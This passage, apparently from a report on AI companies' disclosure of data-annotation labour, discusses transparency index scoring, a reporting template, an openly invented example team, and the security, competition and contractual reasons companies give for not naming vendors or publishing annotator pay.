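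Earlier editions suggest that openness about annotation is fragile. In 2023 all ten companies the researchers assessed were opaque about data labour. Companies disclosed more in 2024, partly because several said they used no human labour to create training data. That is a real disclosure, but it doesn't show how companies that do use annotators treat them. The average total score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell in 2025, although the researchers changed many of the questions that year and scored a different group of companies.

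Under the Index's rules, a developer that buys through vendors can earn a point by saying that it lacks the information and naming who holds it. This is useful because it rewards honesty over a vague assurance and gives journalists and unions someone to ask. But a company that never asked its vendor about wages might earn the same credit as one that publishes them. The rule would be stronger if the developer also had to say when it asked and what the vendor replied. In any case, readers should check the developer's answer as well as its score.

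The Partnership on AI's transparency template covers details that a single point can't, such as the source of the living-wage figure and whether pay covers reading time. NVIDIA's account of Scale AI's pay includes neither. The invented Swahili team could report whether it pays for reading time, but it would have to add the source of its living-wage figure, because $5 an hour is hard to interpret without it.

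A team that fills in the template before work starts is describing a plan. In the Swahili example, the team would truthfully have written in February that every hour was paid, but by May this was no longer true. The team should answer the questions again when the work ends and note beside each answer whether it relied on its own check or on the vendor.

### Reasons for silence

Companies and their vendors can give three main reasons for not publishing this information.

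Security is the most serious reason not to name a vendor. An attacker who knows which vendor is testing an unreleased model knows whose staff to trick into revealing it. People who label violent or political material might also face harassment if outsiders learn where they work. These risks are good reasons to withhold office addresses and staff names, and perhaps to wait until the project is over before naming the vendor, but they are weaker reasons never to name it. Silva identified 30 intermediaries of five large technology companies from public sources, and a determined attacker could do the same.

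Competition is a narrower concern. A list of annotators' specialisms can reveal a product plan. If a developer hires 40 tax lawyers, for example, its rivals can guess that it is working on a tax product. The developer can avoid this by grouping the specialisms into broader categories or publishing the list after the release. Pay rates are less sensitive because vendors already advertise them on public job boards. A rival that learns the rates might offer annotators more, which would be bad for the buyer but good for the annotators.

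Some vendors publicise their clients, which makes it hard for those buyers to claim that the relationship is a trade secret. Wang and colleagues, for example, cited Surge AI's own customer page as one of their references when they wrote that leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists, directly or through vendors.

Signed confidentiality clauses are an obstacle to reporting, and a research team may have had no say in the wording. But the buyer agreed to the contract, and next time it can ask for an exception that lets it publish the names of the vendor and subcontractors, the countries involved, and the lowest and median hourly pay. The contract price can stay secret to protect the vendor's margin, since readers don't need it if they know what annotators earned.

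None of these reasons fully explains the pattern in the Index. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses, took the top three places, although they too have competitors and secrets. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The Index measures transparency in general, so it is only indirect evidence about annotation. If their explanation is right, many companies would disclose more once business customers or regulators asked.

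Some papers and system cards omit details of annotation work because the people writing them don't have the information. The researcher who writes the paper may never have seen the contract, and the procurement officer who negotiated it may not know that a paper is planned. The team can fix this most easily before the project starts, by drafting the statement it hopes to publish and leaving blanks for the facts it doesn't have. It can then request the records it needs to fill those blanks while the buyer can still insist that the vendor provide them.
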